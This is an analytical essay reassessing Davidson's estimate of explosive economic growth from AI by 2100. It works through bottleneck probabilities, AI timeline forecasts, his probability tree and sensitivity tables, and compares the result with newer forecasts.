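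The reply that people already run companies growing by 30% a year only partly answers the objection, because such a company can hire people who trained elsewhere and buy from suppliers with spare capacity. If every company grew that fast, the suppliers would have to as well. AI would remove part of this difficulty, because copying a trained AI system takes far less time than training a person, but people would still need to agree on new laws, standards and ways of organizing work.

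Spending 30% more money each year is easier than adapting to ten years' worth of new technology each year. Electrification, for example, was slow partly because factories had to change their buildings and methods to benefit from it. Davidson cited work suggesting the economic effects of a new technology can lag decades behind its potential.

There are recent signs of such a lag. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Companies have to learn how to use current AI, but a system that could replace a whole team, or start a competing company, would depend much less on existing companies' willingness to change.

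Davidson's biological examples are the weakest of the five replies. Bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions, and phytoplankton, microscopic ocean algae, can double in a day. This shows that no law of nature prevents a complex system from growing by more than 30% a year. But a bacterium only copies itself from existing food, while an economy has to produce thousands of different things in the right proportions. The growth also has to stop very soon, because a single bacterium that kept doubling every ten minutes would outweigh the Earth within a day.

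### Whether 25% is enough

In Appendix G, Davidson refers back to the list of seven limits and the replies to them, says he had done very little research on the question, and gives the 25%. He did not derive it from estimates for each limit. In the main text, he says only that he put less than 50% on a bottleneck preventing 30% growth.

If the seven limits are independent and equally likely to prevent explosive growth, the 25% implies a probability of only about 4% for each, because 1 − 0.96⁷ is about 25%. If each has a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one prevents explosive growth is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Someone could reasonably assign 10% to regulation alone, and another 10% to the time it takes to build mines and power plants.

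The limits are probably not independent, however. If seven limits with a 10% probability each always occurred together, the chance that at least one would prevent explosive growth would be just 10%. For a less extreme case, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that economies are generally hard to speed up, and that each limit has a 45% chance of preventing explosive growth if they are and a 1.25% chance if they aren't. Each limit still has an overall probability of 10%, but the chance that at least one prevents explosive growth is about 26%, close to Davidson's figure.

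These objections are probably correlated to some degree. *Explosive growth from AI automation* warns against treating several of the objections it considers as independent, because they all depend partly on how easily one task or input can replace another. If substitution is easy, the economy can work around both scarce minerals and slow experiments. Fast and capable AI workers would also ease most of these limits at once. Regulation fits the pattern less well, since voters might demand more of it because AI was changing everything so quickly.

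The paper also offers a rough estimate based on history. Growth has increased by about one and a half orders of magnitude (roughly 30-fold) since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck appeared during that time, when population growth stopped keeping up. If bottlenecks appear at a steady but unknown rate, a standard rule for estimating rare events gives the chance of a new one before growth increases another tenfold:

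1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%.

An estimate from a single past bottleneck can't be precise. If growth had increased 100-fold over that time, as it did from 0.03% to 3% on Davidson's dates, the same rule would give 33%. After looking at land, energy and capital, the paper judges 40% too high and such inputs unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But that judgment covers only some of the seven limits.

Appendix G's ten-year rule gives another reason to go above 25%, because growth could start above 30% and still fail to meet the rule if, for example, power ran short in the sixth year. In his replies, Davidson mostly addresses whether an economy can grow that fast at all, and says much less about whether it can do so for a decade.

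A 25% chance of a bottleneck seems somewhat low. Something closer to 40% would be easier to defend, and it would still be below the 50% in Davidson's main text. A 25% chance reduces his estimate for a world with capable AI by a quarter, and a 40% chance would reduce it by two-fifths. Evidence on construction times and the cost of parallel experiments could improve the figure considerably, and Davidson listed the likelihood of a bottleneck among his questions for further research.

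A bottleneck that prevented explosive growth could still allow very fast growth. If there were such a bottleneck, Davidson gave an 80% probability that growth in income per person would pass 5% a year before the bottleneck took effect. Large countries have exceeded 5% before, and it is much closer to the richest countries' 2% growth than 30% is. He gave the other 20% to the possibility that growth would never reach 5%, perhaps because the same unknown bottleneck is already slowing the richest countries down. He called the split somewhat arbitrary.

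## Estimating the chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2080

Bottlenecks and human tasks matter only if someone builds AI capable of driving explosive growth. Davidson thought such AI would have to be as capable as "a virtual worker", and he put the chance of it arriving early enough for growth to pass 30% by 2100 at "about 45%".

### The virtual worker and the 2080 deadline

The growth models assume AI robots that can do every job. Davidson looked for the least capable AI that would have a similar effect. He concluded from the models that it would have to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technology to use. That would take rapid progress in robotics as well as software.

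Davidson then chose a simpler threshold, the "virtual worker", which is AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely, whether as one system or several working together. It can't do physical work such as repairing a roof, but it could help design a machine that does. Davidson believed that a virtual worker would probably lead quickly to the robotics that explosive growth requires, but he didn't argue for this in the report. He called the threshold "extremely rough-and-ready" and said that the true requirement might be higher or lower.

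A lot depends on the unargued step. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, even unlimited remote work alone fell far short of producing a decade of explosive growth. To produce one, a virtual worker would therefore have to build what it needs to work in the rest of the economy, and do so in time.

Davidson provisionally set the deadline for sufficiently capable AI at 2080, without investigating it in depth. This allows 20 years for growth to reach 30%. In the models he studied, that could take a few decades even after machines could replace every worker, because society has to build enough machines to add much to the human workforce. He thought the 2080 deadline was conservative because he expected a virtual worker to bring explosive growth within years, though he again didn't give his reasons.

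The delay is very uncertain. In the earlier example of full automation, it ranged from under 15 years to over 40, depending on how much people reinvested. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of knowledge work. That leaves an equal chance of a longer delay, which would come before most of the construction. Twenty years looks like a reasonable allowance, but not an especially cautious one.

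Moving the deadline has a moderate effect. Cotra gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2050, 70% by 2080 and 80% by 2100. If we interpolate between those figures, her probability is 7 or 8 points higher for a deadline of 2095 than for 2080, and about 13 points lower for 2060.

### How the three sources work

Davidson took his probability from three sources outside the report. The most important was Cotra's framework, which estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when a developer could afford that much. That date depends on how quickly algorithms improve and computation gets cheaper, and on how much developers are willing to spend.

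Suppose each of these three factors doubles the size of an affordable training run every three years. Together they double it every year. If the required run is a million times larger than today's, developers can afford it in about 20 years, because a million is roughly 20 doublings. If it is a billion times larger, they need about 30 years. A thousandfold error in the requirement therefore moves the date by only about a decade, as long as the trends continue. Cotra's low, best and high estimates of the chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2080 were about 40%, 70% and 90%.

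The second source was a 2016 survey in which AI researchers were asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, termed high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, termed full automation of labor. Davidson took a probability of about 60% by 2080 from the first set of answers. The published figure for the second set stopped at 25% by 2075, so he extended it to about 30% by 2080. He averaged the two to get 45%.

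His own report on priors was the third source. It deliberately ignores the technical details of AI and asks how long ambitious research projects tend to take. In a simple version, each year of AI research since 1956 is an attempt that could have succeeded. If the chance of success in the first year was p, then after n years of failure the chance of success in the next m years is

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m).

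If p is 1 in 300, with 65 years of failure so far and 60 years left until 2080, the chance of sufficiently capable AI by then is 60/424, or 14%. Setting p at 1 in 1,000 gives 5%, and 1 in 100 gives 27%. Davidson's low, best and high estimates for 2080, which also drew on growth in research effort and computing power, were similar at about 4%, 15% and 30%.

Early in the growth report, Davidson described Cotra's probabilities as broadly consistent with expert surveys and plausible priors. The claim about priors is hard to accept for 2080, because his highest estimate from priors is below her lowest estimate from computation. An average of the two reflects uncertainty about which method to trust, and neither method supports that average.

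### Why he used 50% instead of 70%

Davidson gave Cotra's framework a weight of 0.7 and the other two sources 0.15 each:

0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%.

He rounded this to 45%. The 50% is his own reading of Cotra's framework. It is closer to her low estimate than to her best guess of 70%, mainly because he put less weight on what she called short-horizon paths. On these paths, an AI system learns mostly from tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes, such as predicting the next word of a text, and can then handle projects that last for months. This training needs much less computation than practicing on the long projects themselves.

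He also thought explosive growth might require more capable AI than Cotra did. He wasn't confident that AI with human-level analytic and scientific skills but no body would be enough, and thought human-level robotics would be needed too. This is hard to reconcile with his virtual-worker threshold, which he had justified by saying that robotics would soon follow. The 44% is therefore best read as the probability of AI capable enough for explosive growth, which may be lower than the probability of a virtual worker.

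The discount matters more than any other choice in the sum:

| Change to Davidson's calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Cotra's best guess (70%) instead of 50% | 58% |
| Cotra's low estimate (40%) instead of 50% | 37% |
| Equal weights for the three sources | 37% |
| Same weights, averaging odds instead of probabilities | 43% |
| Survey's question about tasks only (60%) | 46% |
| Priors left out | 49% |

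The fifth row uses a common alternative to a plain average. It converts each probability into odds, raises the odds to the power of the source's weight, multiplies the results, and converts the product back into a probability. The odds are 1, 0.82 and 0.18, so the combined odds are 1^0.7 × 0.82^0.15 × 0.18^0.15, or about 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. The two methods would differ more if one source were close to 0% or 100%. Here, the choice of method hardly changes the result, while weighting the sources equally lowers it by seven percentage points.

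Davidson didn't explain why he gave Cotra's framework a weight of 0.7. A high weight is defensible because hers was the only one of the three to model what it would take to build the AI. But it means the discount from 70% to 50%, which he explained in a footnote, affects the result more than the other two sources combined.

Averaging in the priors at all is also odd, because a prior is a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the specific evidence. Someone who started at 15% and then studied Cotra's framework would update the 15%, and reaching 50% would require evidence about six times as likely if AI arrives by 2080 as if it doesn't. Keeping the prior as a separate source with a weight of 0.15 makes sense only as a hedge against the possibility that all the specific evidence is misleading. That hedge is reasonable, and it lowers the estimate by five points.

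The sources are also not independent. Davidson wrote one of them, adjusted another and chose the weights. Growth in computing power drives the forecast in Cotra's framework, enters some versions of Davidson's priors and presumably influenced the researchers who answered the survey. All three sources could therefore be wrong for the same reason, for example if more computation stopped producing better AI. This doesn't invalidate the 44%, because an average doesn't require independent sources.

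### Newer forecasts and what they measure

All of these inputs are now at least five years old, and forecasts have changed a lot since. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of forecasters it examined had shortened their estimates in recent years. It also found none of the forecasts especially reliable. The groups follow the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent groups would be.

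The survey has the most direct successor, because AI Impacts, a research group, has repeated it several times. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business publication, reports the latest round. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2047 in the 2023 round and by 2042 in the latest.

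AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. It invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 responses remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

The 2042 date can't simply replace Davidson's 45%, because the same survey round put the 50% date for full automation of occupations at 2098. The gap makes little sense, since machines that can do every task can do every occupation. It was even wider in 2023, at 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of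 AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions into one estimate, and finds that reports of the surveys have mentioned the earlier dates far more often than the later ones.

Davidson had already combined the answers on high-level machine intelligence and full automation in 2021. Combining the new answers the same way changes the estimate less than the headline suggests. The new medians imply a probability by 2080 above 50% for high-level machine intelligence and below 50% for full automation. If the figures were 70% and 45%, for instance, the average would be about 58%.

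A second candidate has a definition much closer to the virtual worker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which had to meet two conditions:

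1. It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

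The dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so they have to be multiplied by 80%. This gives roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The probability by 2080 must then be between 60% and 80%, perhaps about 70%. (Multiplying the medians of two separate questions is only approximate.)

| Forecast | What AI must do | Physical work included | Cost limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Any remote task, as well as a top worker | No | None stated | About 45% by 2080 |
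| Researchers' survey, tasks | Every task, better than workers | Yes | Below human cost | 50% by 2042 |
| Researchers' survey, occupations | Every occupation, better than workers | Yes | Below human cost | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | No | Five times human cost | About 60% by 2065 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | None stated | 75% by 2045 |

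The panel's definition is a little easier to meet than Davidson's, since it leaves out a tenth of the tasks, and those could be bottlenecks for the rest. AI that costs five times as much as a person would also replace few workers at first, but that cost disadvantage is probably temporary. If the price of computation keeps halving every two and a half years, as Epoch AI estimated, it disappears in about six years even without better algorithms.

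Another problem is that the panel predicted what its own members would agree on, and they may agree only after the event or not at all. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an earlier result for a similar reason, after commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that it had presented predictions about the panel's judgment as probabilities of the event itself.

The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress. In April and May 2026, it forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Its median forecasts were between three and four hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that managed three hours and six minutes. This kind of error matters much more for forecasts about 2030 than for forecasts about 2080.

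### Replacing the computation estimate

Cotra's forecast, the input with the largest weight, is the hardest to update. Open Philanthropy notes that she described changes to some of her predictions in 2022. Her median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040. If her whole forecast shifted ten years earlier, her probability for 2080 would equal her old probability for 2090, which is about 75% instead of 70%. Even a large change in the median has little effect on the probability for a date so far away.

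Epoch AI's Direct Approach is a more thorough replacement for Cotra's framework, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the two. It estimates the required computation from scaling laws, the measured relationship between a model's training computation and its performance, instead of Cotra's comparisons with biology. With its default inputs, the Direct Approach gives a median of 2036 and a 70% probability by 2050, while Cotra gave 70% by 2080. But those inputs extrapolate past trends, and Epoch AI doesn't present the output as its staff's overall view.

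Anyone who used this model would also have to decide whether to keep Davidson's discount. Progress since 2021 counts against his main reason for it, because language models, which first learn by predicting text, have come further on the short-horizon path than he expected. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's output on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. AI's success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

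AI systems cannot yet do all the work of a virtual worker. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, but only at "minimally sufficient quality", and a virtual worker has to match the best people. Errors also accumulate over longer projects. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, the project succeeds 28% of the time at a success rate of 88% per task, and 74% of the time at 97%.

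Davidson's other reason for the discount, that explosive growth may need human-level robotics, is untouched by any of this, because the evidence concerns text.

The panel's figure of about 70% is the best replacement for the survey's 45%, with the new survey's average as a lower alternative. The Direct Approach could replace Cotra's 70%, after a discount that is smaller than Davidson's but still allows for robotics. None of these forecasts updates the priors. The simple formula gives 13% at the end of 2026 instead of 14%, because it counts six years of rapid progress as six more failures, which is a good reason to give it less weight than Davidson did. The computation estimate will still matter most. At Davidson's weights, changing it by ten points changes the total by seven, while changing the survey figure by ten points changes the total by one and a half.

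## Combining the estimates into one probability

The 45% chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2080 is the first number in a short calculation. In Appendix G, Davidson arranged his estimates as a tree, with one branch for futures that get such AI in time and one for futures that don't. On the AI branch, he put 80% on the AI having a strong tendency to drive explosive growth, and 75% on no bottleneck preventing it. On the other branch, he gave explosive growth 2%. Together they give

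0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.27 + 0.011 = 28%,

which he rounded to 30%. Almost all of this comes from AI. It is easy to mistake the 30% for the chance of explosive growth once capable AI exists, but that chance is twice as high: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%.

### How Davidson reached 80%

The 80% is the probability that AI robots would drive explosive growth if nothing outside the growth models prevented it. To estimate this probability, Davidson sorted growth theories into idea-based theories, in which incomes rise because research improves technology, and accumulation theories, in which incomes rise because people build up equipment or skills.

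He gave idea-based theories a probability of about 80%. They explain both the long acceleration of growth and the steady growth since 1900, while accumulation theories can produce steady growth only by coincidence. Studies that divide growth among its sources also attribute most of it to total factor productivity, which fits idea-based theories better. With realistic parameter values, these theories predict that AI robots would cause explosive growth, so he took 80% as his starting probability that they would.

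He then raised it to 90%, because some of the other models make the same prediction. Workers become more productive through experience in a 1962 model by Kenneth Arrow, and by acquiring skills in a 1988 model by Robert Lucas. Both models imply explosive growth if machines can replace the workers, but a 1962 model by Marvin Frankel does not. Davidson added that a skeptic could dismiss even the predictions of explosive growth as accidents, because nothing about AI obviously speeds up the accumulation of equipment or skills.

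Models that assume a fixed rate of technological progress give mixed results. In one by Robin Hanson from 2001, if the workforce is constant, long-run growth is

a × g / (1 − a),

where a is capital's share in production and g is the yearly improvement in the technology that makes capital productive. Suppose a is 30% and g is 4.7%, so that output grows by 2% a year. If machines take over all human work and land accounts for the remaining 10% of production, growth rises to 42%. If land accounts for 20%, growth rises only to 19%.

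Finally, Davidson cut the 90% back to 80%, because models of economies that need workers may not apply to an economy that doesn't. If explosive growth never happens when the models fail, this cut implies an 11% chance that the models fail (0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8).

That seems too confident, since no economy has ever run without human workers. If there is a one-in-three chance that the models fail, the 80% falls to 60% and the total to 21%. But explosive growth could still happen if the models fail. If it had a 30% chance in that case, the 80% would fall only to 70%, and the total to 25%.

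The weight on idea-based theories is also open to dispute. In a comment under Davidson's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader described a master's thesis that re-examined the link between population and growth using radiocarbon data. The thesis found a few jumps and long periods of stagnation, with no clear pattern until the past few hundred years. It is weak evidence, because its author warned that much of the work was rushed, but it supports the doubts about ancient growth that Davidson already acknowledged.

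Even a large change in this weight has a limited effect on the total. Suppose the weight falls from 80% to 60%, and the other theories still have an even chance of predicting explosive growth. Davidson's two adjustments then give about 71% instead of 80%, and the total falls from 28% to 25%.

### From a virtual worker to AI robots

The 45% is nominally the probability of a virtual worker, which can do only remote work, while the 80% applies to AI robots that can do any job. The calculation therefore seems to leave out the chance that a virtual worker fails to produce the necessary robots in time. If a virtual worker had an 80% chance of producing them in time, the total would fall to about 23%.

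Davidson had already lowered his forecast partly because he thought explosive growth might need human-level robotics, so adding another step for robotics would count the same doubt twice. But anyone who replaces the 45% with a forecast that covers only remote work does need to allow for robotics.

### Explosive growth without such AI

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth at 2% if sufficiently capable AI isn't developed by 2080. Possible causes include human brain emulations, radical biotechnology and something nobody has imagined. He kept the figure low because he thought growth had accelerated in the past as the number of minds increased, and that another acceleration would probably need AI or some other technology that multiplied minds or made them more capable.

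He described this number as less stable than his others and thought 5% to 10% could be reasonable. At 10%, the total rises to about 33%. This branch covers more than half of all cases, so even small changes to its 2% probability noticeably affect the total.

It also includes cases in which capable AI arrives between 2080 and 2100. Davidson believed that a virtual worker would bring explosive growth within years, so one that arrived in 2085 could still do so by 2100. If his forecast gave a 5% chance of arrival between 2080 and 2095, and the usual 60% chance applied, the total would rise by three percentage points to 31%. The 2080 deadline allows 20 years for growth to reach 30%. If it took that long, these cases would add nothing.

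### The probabilities of slower growth

Davidson also gave probabilities for three slower outcomes, all defined by growth in world output per person:

- In a significant growth increase, growth exceeds 5% a year for more than 20 years, beginning before 2100, but never becomes explosive.
- In steady growth, there is no such increase, and average growth stays between 1.5% and 5%.
- In slow growth, there is no such increase, and average growth is below 1.5%, which he roughly equated with growth below 1% in the richest countries.

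He also divided up the cases without explosive growth. He estimated an 80% chance that, if a bottleneck prevented explosive growth, growth would pass 5% first. For the case where capable AI never arrived in time, he put 65% on slow growth and 35% on steady growth. He got the 65% by starting from the 75% he put on semi-endogenous models, which predict a slowdown, and subtracting 10 points because weaker AI might still raise growth.

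The remaining estimate is for the case where AI arrives but does not tend to drive explosive growth. Davidson started from the same 65% for slow growth but lowered it to 50%, because very advanced AI might at least keep growth steady. This shifts little more than one percentage point of the overall probability from slow to steady growth.

| What happens | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI, tendency to explosive growth, no bottleneck | 27.0% | Explosive |
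| Capable AI, bottleneck after growth passes 5% | 7.2% | 5–30% |
| Capable AI, bottleneck before growth passes 5% | 1.8% | Steady |
| Capable AI, no tendency to explosive growth | 4.5% | Steady |
| Capable AI, no tendency to explosive growth | 4.5% | Slow |
| No such AI, explosive growth from another cause | 1.1% | Explosive |
| No such AI | 18.9% | Steady |
| No such AI | 35.0% | Slow |

These eight cases add up to 100%. Grouping them by outcome gives almost the same figures that Davidson published:

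| Outcome | From the stated inputs | Published | If capable AI arrives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | 28% | 30% | 60% | 2% |
| Growth of 5–30% | 7% | 8% | 16% | 0% |
| Steady growth, 1.5–5% | 25% | 25% | 14% | 34% |
| Slow growth, below 1.5% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 64% |

The published figures add up to 103%. Davidson warned that they wouldn't sum to 100%, because he had rounded each one to a single significant figure or the nearest 5%. Rounding explains the difference between 28% and 30%, but 7.2% should round to 7%, not 8%. He may have rounded the 9% chance of a bottleneck up to 10% before multiplying by 0.8.

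The zero in the last column is a more serious problem. Without a virtual worker by 2080, Davidson gave 2% to growth above 30% but nothing to growth between 5% and 30%. AI that could do most but not all remote work might well push growth past 5%. His 10-point allowance for weaker AI moves probability only from slow to steady growth. If he had given growth between 5% and 30% a 10% chance on this branch, its total probability would have risen from 7% to about 13%, without changing the 28% for explosive growth.

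The definitions can also classify a period that includes very fast growth as steady growth. Suppose income per person grows by 30% a year for eight years and by 2% a year in the other 72 years before 2100. The eight-year burst is too short to count as explosive growth or as a significant growth increase, even though incomes rise more than eightfold during it. Growth averages about 4.5% a year over the whole period, so the period counts as steady growth.

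### Where the objections and stories enter

Most of the objections affect one of Davidson's main estimates, but a few don't enter the calculation. He didn't subtract a separate number for each objection.

| Objection | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| AI may not be able to do enough of the work | The 45% for capable AI |
| Ideas are getting harder to find | The 80%, through the growth models |
| The growth models and ancient data are unreliable | The 80%, through the weight on idea-based theories and the final cut |
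| Regulation, scarce materials and slow experiments | The 25% for a bottleneck |
| Technology may reach physical limits | The 25% for a bottleneck |
| Customers may want human workers | No clear place |
| No sector shows early signs | No separate adjustment |
| Growth of 30% is unprecedented, and some models predict infinite output | No separate adjustment |

Leaving out the lack of early signs makes little difference, because Davidson thought it mattered mainly for growth before 2040 and the calculation covers the whole century. Leaving out the preference for human workers matters more. AI robots are assumed to be able to do any job, but people might still prefer human workers, and that preference isn't among the seven limits he listed for the bottleneck estimate. If a reader gave it, say, a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth when nothing else does, the total would fall to about 23%.

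The probabilities in Appendix G also assume that civilization does not collapse from any cause, as Davidson explained on the Effective Altruism Forum. But if AI reshaped society in some unexpected way that stopped growth, he would count that as a bottleneck. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of collapse before explosive growth could begin would therefore reduce the 28% by a tenth, to about 25%.

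Davidson used the three stories about the growth record in different parts of his estimate instead of averaging them. The standard story mostly describes the branch without capable AI, where he gave steady and slow growth a combined 98%. The explosive growth story affects the estimate through idea-based theories, which account for most of the 80%. Davidson called the ignorance story reasonable and put some weight on it, but it is reflected only in the 2% for unknown causes and in the cut from 90% to 80%.

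This makes the answer depend heavily on AI. Suppose Davidson had instead weighted the stories equally and put the probability of explosive growth at 0% in the standard story, 90% in the explosive growth story and 30% in the ignorance story. The average would be 40%, and learning that capable AI was impossible this century wouldn't change it unless the weights changed. In his tree, learning this reduces the probability to 2%, which is more sensible given his belief that falling birth rates ended the earlier acceleration.

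### Why several different probabilities are in circulation

Davidson gave several figures for the chance of explosive growth by 2100: above 10%, about 25%, about 30%, and a range of 15% to 60%. These figures describe different things, but they are compatible.

The 10% is a lower bound. In the report's conclusion, Davidson put the probability that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the probability of explosive growth if it does at more than one-third. Multiplying 0.3 by 1/3 gives 10%. His central estimates of these probabilities are higher, at 45% and 60%, so a reader who stops at the conclusion could come away with a probability a third as high as the one in Appendix G.

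The 25% comes from the blog post, where Davidson called it his current central estimate and referred readers to Appendix G. Rounding alone may explain the difference from 30%. If he rounded to the nearest 5%, the AI branch's 27% would become 25%. Adding one percentage point from the other branch gives 28%, which would become 30%.

The range reflects how unstable Davidson's judgment was. He wrote that "on a different day" he might have put the probability as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Neither figure needs extreme assumptions. A 30% chance of capable AI and a 40% chance of a bottleneck give 16%, while an 80% chance of capable AI and a 75% chance that explosive growth follows give 60%. He did consider it robust that explosive, steady and slow growth each deserved a probability of more than 10%.

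### Whether splitting the forecast lowered it

After multiplying 0.8 by 0.75 to get 60%, Davidson wrote that he would have chosen something "more like 75%" if he had directly judged the chance of explosive growth given AI robots. He added that the 60% might therefore be too low, but he kept it. Using 75% instead would make the total 35%.

Multiplying several cautious estimates can produce an answer that is too low. In Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who avoid confident-looking probabilities can make anything seem improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give only an 11% chance overall. He uses the example of Donald Trump, whom prediction markets in late March 2016 gave about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates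 and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, and either number might have looked overconfident by itself.

Davidson multiplied only three main estimates, so this effect can't explain a very large error. But he thought he had been somewhat conservative at several points. If each of the three estimates were a tenth lower than it should be, the correct values would be 50%, 89% and 83%, and the total would be 38% instead of 28%.

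A related mistake is to estimate the probability of a later step without fully imagining that the earlier steps have succeeded. *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* lists this first among the causes of the problem and suggests that the forecaster Nate Silver did it with Trump. Silver probably judged the later primaries by his original view of Trump, rather than by what he would believe after Trump had won the earlier ones. Davidson's bottleneck estimate should likewise assume a world that already has AI robots and an economy with a strong tendency toward explosive growth. Someone who pictures today's mines and laboratories instead will overestimate the chance of a bottleneck.

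Davidson may also have counted one doubt twice. Most of the 20% he gave to AI having no tendency to drive explosive growth was for the possibility that no existing theory describes such an economy. The 25% for bottlenecks includes limits that nobody has foreseen, so both numbers partly cover the possibility that something missing from the models will keep growth down. If the 25% included all of the 20%, the chance of explosive growth would be 75%, the same as his direct judgment. With no overlap, it would be 55%. His calculation avoids double counting only if he chose the 25% after setting aside the cases in which the models fail.

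Evidence on whether splitting a forecast into parts improves it is limited. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, a 2024 paper, compares people's direct probabilities with probabilities recombined from their component judgments, on questions about politics, products and sports. One of the four methods of recombining did worse than direct judgment. But recombining could also make forecasts less scattered and reduce average error among people who knew less about a question. The paper tested predictions of what an adversary would do, so it provides little evidence about multiplying a few probabilities for events decades away.

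Another approach is to use the parts as evidence without multiplying them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that divides a question into up to five smaller ones. Other forecasters answer these without knowing the original question. The first forecaster then forecasts the original question again, using their answers as evidence. Davidson could have done something similar by comparing his 60% with his 75% and choosing a number between them. If he had chosen 68%, for instance, the total would have been about 32%.

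The step-by-step figure of 60% seems easier to defend than the direct judgment, which leaves only 25% for everything that could go wrong after AI robots arrive. Davidson gave that much to bottlenecks alone, and even that was probably too low. A person who judges the whole question at once may forget some of the obstacles.

The total also depends on which parts a forecaster splits. If Davidson had treated his seven bottlenecks as independent and given each 10%, the total would have fallen to 18%. Splitting the alternative causes of explosive growth into four independent ones at 2% each, instead of giving them 2% together, would have raised the total to about 31%.

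### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one part of the calculation at a time and leaves the others at Davidson's values.

| Change | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Bottleneck 40% instead of 25% | 23% |
| Bottleneck 50% | 19% |
| Tendency to explosive growth 90% instead of 80% | 31% |
| Tendency to explosive growth 50% | 18% |
| Explosive growth without capable AI 10% instead of 2% | 33% |
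| Explosive growth given AI judged directly, at 75% | 35% |
| Capable AI 15%, from Davidson's report on priors alone | 11% |
| Capable AI 58%, using Cotra's best guess of 70% at Davidson's weights | 36% |
| Capable AI 58%, using current forecasts at Davidson's weights | 36% |
| Capable AI 70%, from the current expert panel alone | 43% |
| Capable AI certain | 60% |

The 58% from current forecasts needs some judgment. The updated inputs are about 75% from Cotra, about 70% from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in place of the old survey, and 13% from priors. Davidson took 20 points off Cotra's original figure, and taking off half as much now, mainly to allow for robotics, leaves 65%. At his weights,

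0.7 × 65% + 0.15 × 70% + 0.15 × 13% = 58%.

Cotra's original best guess, without any discount, happens to give the same result. The panel's 70% by itself gives a higher total of 43%, but the panel forecast AI that does remote work, so that total makes no allowance for robotics.

The chance of capable AI matters most. A ten-point change in it moves the total by almost six points, while the same change in either the 80% or the bottleneck estimate moves the total by about three and a half. Informed people also disagree more about the chance of capable AI. Even the best guesses in Davidson's sources ranged from 15% to 70%, which is enough to move the total from 11% to 43%. Changing the chance of a bottleneck from 10% to 50% lowers the total only from 33% to 19%.

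Changes to different inputs can also cancel. Current forecasts make capable AI more likely than Davidson thought, while 40% is a more defensible chance of a bottleneck than his 25%. Making both changes gives

0.58 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.02 = 29%,

almost exactly his original result. But the chance of explosive growth once capable AI arrives is then 48% instead of 60%.

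## Comparing the result with other people's judgments

Davidson's 30% can be compared with another forecast only if both describe the same event, by the same date and under the same condition. The condition causes the most difficulty. Davidson's calculation gives about 30% without assuming that capable AI will arrive, and 60% if it arrives by 2080.

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI, confuses Davidson's two probabilities. Its introduction describes his 30% as "conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI systems", but his conditional probability is 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu put their own conditional probability at about even, so they are, if anything, slightly less optimistic than Davidson. A reader who trusted their description of his estimate would think them much more optimistic.

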